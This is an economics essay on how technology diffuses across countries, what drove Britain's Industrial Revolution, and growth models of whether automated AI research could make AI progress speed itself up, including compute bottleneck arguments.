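Adoption delays have become much shorter, and they have fallen faster outside the West. But the gap in intensity of use is wider for newer technologies than for older ones. These two trends help explain why incomes diverged even as technology spread. Western countries were 1.9 times as rich as the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times as rich in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, differences in adoption accounted for about three quarters of this divergence. If intensity of use had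 stayed at its early levels, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

They don't know why intensity diverged. A greater need for capital in newer technologies isn't an obvious explanation, because the pattern appears in heart surgery and liver transplants as well as in steel furnaces. Institutions are also hard to blame, because they have become more alike across countries.

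Poorer countries catch up in their use of any given technology, but new technologies keep opening new gaps. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap in the use of a typical technology closes by about 4 percent a year.

The pattern may have changed recently. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies and found that developing countries are closing the gap in intensity for those invented since 1990. For 4G mobile networks, it estimates an average delay of only two years and an intensity 35 percent higher in developing countries than in advanced ones. This evidence is thin, because it covers only three generations of mobile network and counts the people living within reach of a signal rather than those who use it. Some newer technologies have also spread slowly, with average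 delays of 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

### Research done abroad

Rich countries also depend on each other's inventions. In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) estimated how much the five leading research economies benefit from one another's research. They used patents to trace where ideas went, because inventors have little reason to pay for a patent in a country where they don't expect anyone to use the invention. They concluded that foreign research is about two thirds as potent as domestic research, and that the United States and Japan together drive at least two thirds of growth in each of the five countries. They attributed 87 percent of France's productivity growth to research done abroad.

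For most countries the foreign share is 90 percent or more, according to Keller (2004), in *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of this literature. Such figures are high mainly because most countries do only a small part of the world's research. If a country does 10 percent of it, and foreign research counts for two thirds as much as its own, the foreign share is:

(2/3 × 90) ÷ [(2/3 × 90) + 10] = 86 percent

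For a country that does 1 percent of the world's research, the same sum gives almost 99 percent.

Eaton and Kortum's model also attributes all long-run productivity growth to research somewhere in the world. It estimates how much of that growth comes from each country's research but doesn't test whether research caused all of it. If research caused only half of French productivity growth, the contribution of foreign research would fall from 87 to about 44 percent. The estimates are still a good reason not to judge research's contribution to growth by a country's domestic spending. This applies to the United States too, whose official accounts omit foreign R&D.

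Countries that mainly adopt technology can also become inventors. Eugster, Ho and colleagues report in *Technology Diffusion and Global Living Standards* that five countries held about three quarters of the world's stock of internationally patented inventions between 1995 and 2014. But South Korea and China have since become major innovators.

### The dispute over East Asia

Young (1995) found in *The Tyranny of Numbers* that more labour and capital explained most of the growth of the East Asian economies. More people took jobs, workers became better educated, and investment rates rose everywhere except in Hong Kong. Output per person grew by 6 to 7 percent a year for two and a half decades, according to the working-paper version, but much less growth was left after Young subtracted the contributions of these inputs. This remainder is TFP growth, which one might expect to be very fast if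 catch-up growth consists of adopting better technology. Singapore's government supplied data for the study but disagreed with all of Young's conclusions, according to the acknowledgements of the 1994 draft.

In 2002 the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged these estimates using wages and returns on capital instead of quantities. Since all output is paid out to either capital or labour, TFP growth should also equal:

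(capital share × growth in the return on capital) + (labour share × growth in wages)

If a country only adds more machines, each new one adds less to output and the return on capital should fall. The return didn't fall in Singapore, which suggested to Hsieh that the official accounts overstated investment. In Comin and Hobijn's summary of the dispute, Young's method gives annual TFP growth of −0.7 percent for Singapore and Hsieh's gives 2.2 percent. For Taiwan, the figures are 2.1 and 3.7 percent. The two methods roughly agree about South Korea and Hong Kong.

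Hsieh's evidence makes it hard to believe that Singapore had no TFP growth. But even TFP growth of 2.2 percent is only about a third of the growth in output per person, so Young's broader point still holds for Singapore.

Growth accounts can understate technology's role by recording better machines as more capital. Comin and Hobijn found that the four economies adopted technologies invented before 1950 very late, often later than countries in sub-Saharan Africa did, but adopted newer ones about as quickly as rich countries did. Investment was probably one of the main ways they adopted technology. These economies needed enormous investment as well as access to ideas, which supports Erdil and Barnett in one respect. But equally heavy investment in the machines of 1950 would have run into diminishing returns much sooner.

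### Why copying takes effort

Access to a technology's design is rarely enough to adopt it. Keller cites a 1977 study by David Teece of multinational companies transferring technology to their own subsidiaries, where nobody had a reason to keep secrets. The transfer still accounted for almost 20 percent of total project costs on average. Much practical knowledge is tacit, meaning the people who have it can't fully write it down, so others often have to learn it from them in person.

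Learning from others also depends on what one already knows. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is named after a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially. It argues that this ability comes largely from earlier knowledge of related subjects. For example, a chemical company with its own laboratory can identify important results in a rival's publications that a company without chemists might miss.

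If a firm needs its own research to learn from rivals, large spillovers give it a reason to do more research. This counters the usual expectation that firms do less research when rivals can learn from it. Cohen and Levinthal found signs that the first effect can outweigh the second in some industries, although this wasn't a direct test of their model.

Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, looked for the same effect in industries across twelve rich countries. They found that R&D helps an industry both invent and catch up with the most productive country, and that the effect on catching up is large enough to matter economically. An educated workforce also helped, while trade had only a small effect.

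Suppose extra R&D lets an industry close a further 2 percent of its productivity gap with the leader each year. An industry half as productive as the leader would gain about 1.4 percentage points of annual growth, but one only 10 percent behind would gain about 0.2 points. Estimates based on American industries, many of which are at or near the frontier, would therefore miss most of this benefit from catching up.

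Formal R&D thus contributes to adoption as well as invention, so not all catch-up growth is growth without research. But copying doesn't count as formal R&D, so a poor country may report almost no research even if its engineers spend their days getting foreign methods to work.

### Where the growth begins

The adoption studies support Erdil and Barnett's point that TFP varies between countries for many reasons besides R&D. But comparing countries at one date can't measure how much the advancing frontier contributes to growth, because every country faces the same frontier. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, incomes rise 13.3-fold in the West and 4.5-fold elsewhere between 1820 and 2000. Differences in adoption explain the gap, but both increases would be much smaller if the frontier had not advanced.

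A country with a 45-year delay in adopting technology could keep growing for decades even if all invention stopped tomorrow. If the frontier had been growing at 2 percent a year, catching up completely would raise the country's income about 2.4-fold, and then growth would end. If adoption stopped instead, its technological progress would end immediately. Adoption is therefore the more urgent problem for such a country for a long time, even if all progress ultimately depends on invention.

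The cross-country data are therefore better evidence about who benefits from new technology, and when, than about what produces it. They show that research alone is not enough for growth, which Erdil and Barnett's critics can accept. They barely test the one-fifth figure, which concerns a country with much less left to copy. Comin and Mestieri assume that the technological frontier advances, and their results would be the same whether laboratories or factory workers had advanced it.

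### If AI moves the frontier faster

Faster research would take time to raise output, even in leading countries. Comin and Mestieri assume that the technological frontier began to advance faster in 1765, but growth in their simulated Western economy doesn't pick up until about 1830. In a version where adoption delays and intensity of use never improve, the rest of the world takes around 80 years longer to benefit, and its income gap with the West roughly doubles by 2000.

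Today's shorter adoption delays would still matter if AI made the frontier advance much faster. If frontier growth rose from 2 to 10 percent a year and a follower stayed 15 years behind, the follower would keep growing at 2 percent for 15 years before its growth also rose to 10 percent. By then the leader, once about 35 percent richer, would be more than four times as rich.

This assumes that adoption only lags behind invention. There may instead be a limit to how many new methods an economy can absorb each year, because people have to build plants, train staff and change regulations. If so, faster research would produce more unused inventions without raising growth, and automating the work of adoption would be worth more than automating research. The historical record fits a delay better than a fixed limit, since countries eventually sped up after the Industrial Revolution. But the record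 contains no case of the technological frontier advancing by close to 10 percent a year.

AI could also make adoption easier. A firm that lacks engineers with the right background could use AI systems that already have much of the written knowledge it needs, though those systems would still have to acquire the tacit knowledge. Generative AI spread unusually fast, with ChatGPT alone drawing about 500 million users a month by mid-2023, according to Fink and colleagues. But the history of telephones and cars suggests that how early a technology reaches a country is a poor guide to how intensively the country will eventually use it.

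## Historical evidence from the Industrial Revolution

The first lasting acceleration of economic growth began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, long before firms had research departments. But inventors of the time spent years and large sums on deliberate experiments, and much of that work would probably count as R&D today, so the period isn't clear evidence that growth can take off without research. The evidence supports Besiroglu's view that invention depended on many other changes, but it can't show how much of the growth invention caused.

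### A slow start

Economic historians once thought that British productivity took off soon after 1800. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that TFP grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830. He relied on output figures that earlier researchers had calculated from money incomes with an unsuitable price index. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the figures sharply downwards, and later estimates of output are slightly lower still for those three decades. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, used the revised data to calculate these annual growth rates:

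| Period | Output (%) | Output per hour (%) | TFP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–60 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–80 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–30 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–56 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–73 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

On these figures, TFP rose by only about 13 percent in the seventy years after 1760, compared with about 25 percent in the seventeen years after 1856. Output grew about 2.6-fold between 1760 and 1830, mostly because total hours of work more than doubled.

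The data on hours are unreliable, and one alternative series implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. But Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, also found slow TFP growth when they calculated it from wages and other input prices, the method Hsieh used for Singapore. Their estimate is close to zero for 1770 to 1800. Unlike Crafts, they found faster growth in the next thirty years.

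Productivity grew slowly because the new technology affected only a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 5 percent of output and its TFP grows by 3 percent a year, it adds 0.15 percentage points to national TFP growth. Crafts estimated that steam power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. In another paper, Crafts notes that Britain was already more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than he and others had assumed in the 1980s. The industrial workforce therefore grew less than they had thought, and output per industrial worker grew faster, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed.

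Growth soon after an invention can understate its eventual effect. Between 1800 and 1830, TFP accounted for only about a tenth of Britain's output growth, even though the country already had spinning machines, Watt's steam engine and a cheaper way of making wrought iron. TFP accounted for two thirds of the rise in output per hour, but that rise was very small. Recent estimates of R&D's share of US growth could likewise miss benefits that take decades to arrive.

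### Whether high wages made machines pay

Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive compared with capital and coal. A machine that saved labour could therefore pay for itself in Britain but lose money elsewhere. His main example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, invented in the mid-1760s. A typical early jenny let one woman spin cotton on 24 spindles at once. It cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel cost about one.

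Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated the return on buying a jenny. In his central case, a woman spins for the equivalent of 100 full days a year, and the jenny triples her output per day. She can then make the same amount of yarn in 33 days, which saves 67 days of labour:

| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Wage for a full day | 6.25 | 9 |
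| Labour saved each year (67 days) | 417 | 600 |
| Yearly repairs | 84 | 280 |
| Net yearly saving | 333 | 320 |
| Annual return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

The spinning jenny's net annual saving was about 40 percent of its price in England but only 11 percent in France. Other investments returned around 15 percent, so the jenny was a good purchase only in England. Allen calculates a return of −5.2 percent for India, where he had to estimate the jenny's price indirectly. Actual use fits this pattern, since Britain reportedly had about 20,000 jennies in 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790 even though its government had promoted them. In the published version, Allen (2009) concluded that French and Indian producers had no reason to mechanise, whatever their institutions or culture.

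Allen's calculation assumes that the spinner leaves her jenny idle on the 67 days she saves. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, assume instead that she keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn. With Allen's prices, the return rises to 139 percent in England and 54 percent in France, so French spinners should have bought jennies too. This version values the extra yarn at the cost of spinning it by hand, which is reasonable only until machine-made yarn drives the price down, but it still leaves the French reluctance to buy jennies unexplained.

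Historians also dispute how much spinners earned. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected about 2,500 observations of spinners' pay from sources such as account books, workhouse records and merchants' letters. They found that most hand spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day, and that pay did not rise markedly before the jenny. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that most of these women probably worked part-time. He estimated that a full day's work paid 8 pence and that women worked 40 percent of full time, which also gives average earnings of 3.2 pence a day. He added that many records of women's output came from charities and spinning schools, whose workers were unusually slow. Humphries and Schneider, in *Wages at the wheel*, object that his reply rests on an ahistorical account.

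The disagreement matters because Allen's result is sensitive to the wage. If 3.5 pence was the pay for a full day, his formula gives an English return of about 12 percent, too low to justify buying a jenny. If it was for less than half a day, his original result holds. With the method Gragnolati and colleagues prefer, the return would exceed 70 percent even at 3.5 pence a day, and high wages would not be needed to explain why English spinners bought jennies.

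The figures for builders' wages in London, another important piece of evidence for expensive English labour, overstate what workers earned. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, found that historians had taken them from the bills that building contractors sent to institutions such as Westminster Abbey. The workers received 20 to 30 percent less than the amounts billed. London pay was therefore lower than Amsterdam's and, until 1780, little higher than elsewhere in north-western Europe.

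Such a correction would narrow the gap Allen finds between England and France but not close it. He estimates that wages relative to the cost of capital were up to two and a half times as high in England as in France. If the southern English labourers in his data also earned 25 percent less than he assumed, that figure would fall only to a little over two, because lower wages also make machines cheaper to build.

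Even if Allen is right about wages, research may still have been important. He describes eighteenth-century invention as research and development, and argues that high wages led to growth partly by making this research profitable.

### Useful knowledge and mechanical skill

Joel Mokyr gives more weight to the supply of knowledge. He argues that an "Industrial Enlightenment" spread technical knowledge through encyclopedias and learned societies, and brought scientists into contact with manufacturers. James Watt, for example, knew the chemist Joseph Black and belonged to the Lunar Society, a club of scientists and industrialists. Henry Cort, who developed a cheaper way to make wrought iron, also consulted Black.

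Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer tested a similar idea in 2015 with subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a mid-eighteenth-century French reference work. French cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once the country began to industrialise, but literacy did not predict growth. Subscribers may have lived in cities that would have grown anyway, but the result suggests that a small, well-informed elite mattered more than widespread schooling.

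Theoretical knowledge alone was not enough to start the Industrial Revolution. The leading theorists of machines lived in France, where Gaspard de Prony published a better account of steam engines in 1790 than any in English. Jacques de Vaucanson built an advanced lathe around 1750, forty years before similar machines appeared in Britain and the United States, but nobody in France developed it further. In Britain, James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny without being able to read.

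Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain's advantage lay in its craftsmen. Watt built his first experimental engine in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly, and he made little progress until he moved to Matthew Boulton's metal works in Birmingham in 1774. Cotton mills needed accurate gears and rollers, so they hired watchmakers. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) makes a similar case for wrights, who were highly skilled mechanical craftsmen, and argues that technical competence mattered much more than schooling.

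Kelly and colleagues tested their argument by comparing 41 English counties. They measured industrialisation by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. They estimated how many skilled mechanics each county had beforehand by using the 1851 census to find the occupations of men aged 60 and over who were born there. Most of these men would have begun apprenticeships in the late 1790s, under masters trained a generation earlier.

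In the working-paper version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) report that mechanical skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets explain 70 percent of the variation in textile employment. The share of men working in textiles was about 2 percent higher where there were 1 percent more skilled workers, and about 6 percent lower where wages were 1 percent higher. Literacy, local banks and proximity to coal explained little of the variation.

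Skilled workers might have moved to an area because it already had mills. To deal with this, Kelly and colleagues used the mid-eighteenth-century cost of becoming an apprentice watchmaker, which they expected to be low where metalworkers were already plentiful. The result stayed the same. Skill and low wages did little to explain the location of industries with static technology, such as shoemaking.

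The finding that low-wage counties industrialised first does not necessarily contradict Allen's argument, which compares England with other countries. The study covers only 41 counties, and comparing them can't measure the effect of anything they all shared, such as national laws or the Royal Society. The study is therefore better evidence of why Lancashire overtook the south of England than of why British growth accelerated.

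### Invention becomes a profession

Earlier bursts of invention had all ended without transforming an economy, according to NBER's *Engineers and the Industrial Revolution in 19th Century Britain* (2022). *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) suggests that the burst during the Industrial Revolution lasted partly because invention became a job. Engineers' share of British patents rose from almost none before 1760 to about 10 percent in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 20 percent by the 1840s and just under 30 percent by the 1860s.

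Engineers produced more and better patents than other inventors, covered a wider range of technology, and more often worked with partners. Individual inventors also became more productive once they began to call themselves engineers, so "engineer" was not just a new name for an old kind of inventor. French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise, and many of the engineers active in France were British.

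Productivity growth increased at about the same time as the engineers' share of patents, but this doesn't show that engineers caused it. Other inventors still held more than 70 percent of patents in the 1860s, and some important inventions had no patent. Hanlon's growth model, which builds on Romer's, shows how specialist inventors could have raised growth but doesn't measure how much they did. If he is right, a change in how people did research helped sustain the acceleration, which is closer to Amodei's hopes for AI than to Erdil and Barnett's. An essay for the Hoover Institution based on Hanlon's paper directly compares this change with AI, but calls history a limited tool for such questions.

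### The horsepower comparison

Besiroglu is right that the Industrial Revolution was more than a "horsepower explosion," at least in its early decades. Kelly and colleagues cite estimates that water supplied about 70 percent of British industrial power in 1800 and coal only 20 percent, and that coal overtook water around 1830. Steam power spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton in 1800. Coal mattered earlier as a source of heat for metalworking, and the skills metalworkers acquired were later used to build machines.

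The evidence on Besiroglu's complementary changes is more mixed. Better transport let regions specialise, and the navy and prosperous households created a market for precise metal goods. He also mentions finance, but the number of local banks did not help predict which counties would industrialise. The changes also did not all happen at once. Much of the movement of workers from farming to industry took place before 1760, so it may have helped make faster growth possible, but it can't explain why growth sped up when it did.

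Horsepower is also a poor analogy for automated research, because more power mainly helps people use existing machines, whereas an AI researcher might design new ones. A sudden increase in the number of inventors and skilled mechanics would be a closer parallel. In France, good designs achieved little without enough people to build and improve them, which supports the Mechanize founders' argument. But the mechanics France lacked would have spent much of their time solving technical problems, so it was partly short of inventive skill too.

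### Deliberate invention before R&D departments

Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting the jenny, with financial support from Robert Peel, a farmer and cloth merchant. Allen estimates that the jenny cost no more than £500 to develop, or about ten years of a weaver's income. Richard Arkwright's rival spinning machine had cost £13,000 by 1774, according to one of his backers. In the 1740s John Wyatt and Lewis Paul reportedly spent at least £50,000 on a similar machine that failed. Samuel Crompton experimented for at least six years to develop the mule, which combined features of the jenny and Arkwright's machine.

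These inventors were trying to make something new, didn't know whether they would succeed and often had outside funding. Their projects would probably meet most of the OECD's tests for R&D. A statistician who counted only the work of research departments would have found no R&D in 1780 and attributed none of Britain's growth to R&D, even if these projects had caused all of that growth.

Other improvements came from ordinary production. Spinning jennies grew from 12 spindles to 80 or more as many people made unpatented improvements, and furnace workers learned from experience how to handle their local coal. Without detailed cost records like those Hollander had for Du Pont's rayon plants, it is hard to tell how much of the productivity gain came from planned experiments rather than practice.

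### What one case can show

Britain in 1780 had skilled mechanics, cheap coal, learned societies, a strong navy, overseas colonies and perhaps high wages. Its industrialisation is a single case, so any of these, or any combination of them, could explain it. Countries that industrialised later are not independent tests, because they could copy British machines and hire British engineers. Comparisons between counties, or with France, help to rule out some explanations, but they mostly concern where the new technology spread.

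One case can therefore support only a weak general rule, that new technology usually needs other skills and industries before it raises growth. The rule doesn't include a time frame. Watt waited six years for a cylinder that fitted, while large productivity gains from the inventions of the 1760s took more than half a century to appear across the economy.

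## Models of AI research that improves AI

A better AI system can do more AI research, which may bring the next system sooner. Most earlier inventions, such as spinning machines and better seeds, couldn't contribute to research in this way. Erdil and Barnett's figure of one-fifth comes from an economy in which this kind of feedback was weak, so it may be a poor guide to AI. Rough estimates suggest that the feedback is now a little over half as strong as it would need to be for AI progress to keep speeding up by itself, and that it is getting stronger. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it.

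### How far AI research differs from other research

Some feedback of this kind is old. For example, better computer chips run the software that engineers use to design chips, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks AI may take over more of the work than earlier technologies did. If AI systems became expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

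In Bloom and colleagues' data, chip density responded far more strongly to extra research than productivity in the whole economy did. Yet progress in chips stayed steady instead of speeding up, because faster chips helped engineers without replacing them. High returns to research lead to self-sustaining acceleration only if the research also produces more research effort. In AI, self-sustaining acceleration means progress that keeps speeding up through AI's own contribution, with human labour and computing power fixed.

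Evidence from other fields remains relevant because ideas usually get harder to find and research usually needs other inputs besides researchers. AI research could avoid either problem, but its ability to improve the AI that does the research is no reason to assume that it will.

### Diminishing returns when AI does the research

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train an AI model to a given level of ability. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

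The table applies the idea production function to this case. It assumes that efficiency first doubles in eight months and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work:

| Return to research | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (as in the whole US economy) | 32 months | 128 months |
| 0.8 | 9.5 months | 11.3 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 | 6.3 months | 5 months |

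If returns to AI research were the same as those across the economy, even fully automated research would soon become very slow. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that returns are higher in AI software and that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated returns in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

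The margins of error are wide, however, and Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers. A count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models, such as residual connections, a design feature borrowed from computer vision. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, inputs grew slightly faster than efficiency, which implies a return just under 1.

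### The feedback condition

People still do much of the research, so a high return alone can't show whether progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derived a condition that also covers partial automation:

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

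Each term is an elasticity. A 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort and produces further efficiency gains. If those further gains exceed 1 percent, progress speeds up without more people or chips, but if they are less than 1 percent, the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They estimate the terms as follows:

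- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. They assume that research effort has too, so the return to research is about 1.
- Comparing models' scores with the computing power used in training gives 6.5 for the response of ability to efficiency. Tripling efficiency therefore adds about 7 points to the index.
- They found almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to ability, so they calculated how large the response would have to be.

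The product exceeds 1 only if this last response exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Seven such gains would nearly triple research productivity, which is roughly the increase needed to triple efficiency again.

For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, and the condition becomes:

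1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.57

At this rate, tripling efficiency would raise research productivity by only about 85 percent.

### How firm the calibration is

Two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They are least certain about the effect of greater ability on algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

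The fourfold gain is self-estimated, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably too high. It also covers only the productivity of staff, and research needs computing power too. If pay is a third of research costs, staff who are four times as productive raise research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent for each point on the index.

But 9 percent is also an average over 16 points, and the gain per point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, each of those points would have brought a gain of more than 15 percent, and the condition would already hold.

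The pace of algorithmic progress matters just as much. This table applies several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with everything else unchanged:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. However, research effort may have grown faster than the calibration assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold.

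### Narrow and broad abilities

The feedback condition requires only that AI gets better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities used in AI research narrow and those that matter across the economy broad. An AI system can quickly test whether a change makes training cheaper, but it can't as easily test whether its management advice is good. Algorithms could therefore improve ever faster while the ability to do most paid work improved at an ordinary pace.

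Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, mainly affecting fields such as software and mathematics. It could spread if the systems discovered, for instance, how to learn new jobs from very few examples. If it stayed narrow, Erdil and Barnett could be wrong about the pace of AI research but still right about where most economic value comes from.

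An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total used would only halve, so efficiency would double and then stop improving. Some improvements also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed.

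Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives a similar threshold and adds that rapid progress doesn't prove it has been crossed, because more staff and chips can speed up research without strengthening the feedback. A laboratory can also cross the threshold and later fall back below it as improvements get harder to find. Because laboratories learn from one another, a whole industry could be above the threshold even if no single company was. Estimates based on one company's productivity might leave this out, much as a firm's own profits exclude the spillovers from its research.

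### Erdil and Barnett's bottleneck argument

More AI researchers may not help much if they have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets this problem aside and considers only whether AI can take over researchers' thinking. The model has two variables, the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. More copies of a weak system are not enough, just as no number of first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. But if AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

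Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the first kind of progress and 1.07 for the second. The lower return determines the outcome, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of simulations. In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett similarly call such an acceleration about as likely as not under the same assumption, that researchers' effort is the only input.

They think that assumption is probably wrong. AI research also uses experimental compute, which is computing power for research experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Among the kinds of software they studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how easily clever researchers could do without them.

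The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. If it is below one, the scarcer input holds output back. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. A standard formula shows what it would imply:

research output = [w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × researchers^ρ]^(1/ρ)

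Here w is the weight on compute, and ρ equals (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity, or −0.43 for an elasticity of 0.7. Both inputs equal 1 today. If the number of researchers grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the researchers' term shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. With equal weights, that leaves:

0.5^(−2.33) = 5

Unlimited researchers would therefore make research only about five times as productive as today. Ten times as many researchers would multiply research output by 2.4, a hundred times as many by 3.7, and a thousand times as many by 4.5.

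The ceiling is very sensitive to both numbers:

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute's weight 1/3 | Compute's weight 1/2 | Compute's weight 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 81 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.9 | about 20,000 | 512 | 38 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If companies divide their spending efficiently, the weight on compute equals its share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is about two thirds, so equal weights may give researchers too much weight. But a modest change in the elasticity matters more. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 turns a limited speed-up into one that could feel unlimited for years.

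Erdil and Barnett claim that with an elasticity of 0.7, a software-driven acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but the formula gives a similar result. Suppose the return to research is 1 and unlimited AI researchers become available at once, making research five times as productive. By the time efficiency has improved fivefold, further progress is five times as hard, and efficiency is again growing at today's rate. If efficiency now triples each year, the fivefold improvement takes about nine months instead of a year and a half. With a return of 1.5, efficiency would improve about elevenfold before its growth fell back to today's rate.

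Erdil and Barnett also argue from experience. Software libraries, laboratory equipment and early AI coding tools had automated much research work by March 2025 without any dramatic acceleration. This is weaker evidence, because people still had to do the remaining tasks, and AI coding systems have improved greatly since. They admit that all their evidence on the bottleneck is of low quality and that AI research might be an exception. They conclude only that a software-driven acceleration is unlikely by default.

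### Conflicting estimates from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from AI research itself. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace researchers with computing power, they should buy much more of it per employee when its relative price falls.

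Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so halving the relative price of computing power would lead companies to use six times as much of it per employee. Computing power and employees would then be good substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips would not necessarily stop an acceleration.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Progress then depends on how many such experiments a company can run. This model gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

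Companies devoted a larger share of their research budgets to computing, but the implications differ between the two models. The first uses the price of a unit of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages, so the larger share suggests that companies substituted computing for labor. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose even relative to wages because training runs grew so fast. In that model, companies spent a larger share on something that had become more expensive, as one would expect if they couldn't do without it.

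The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't matter, but the second model depends heavily on the ratio having stayed the same. The first result also depends on how computing costs are calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as qualitatively similar, but one alternative calculation lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below one, although with equal weights it would still allow research output to rise about 300-fold.

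### Replies to the bottleneck argument

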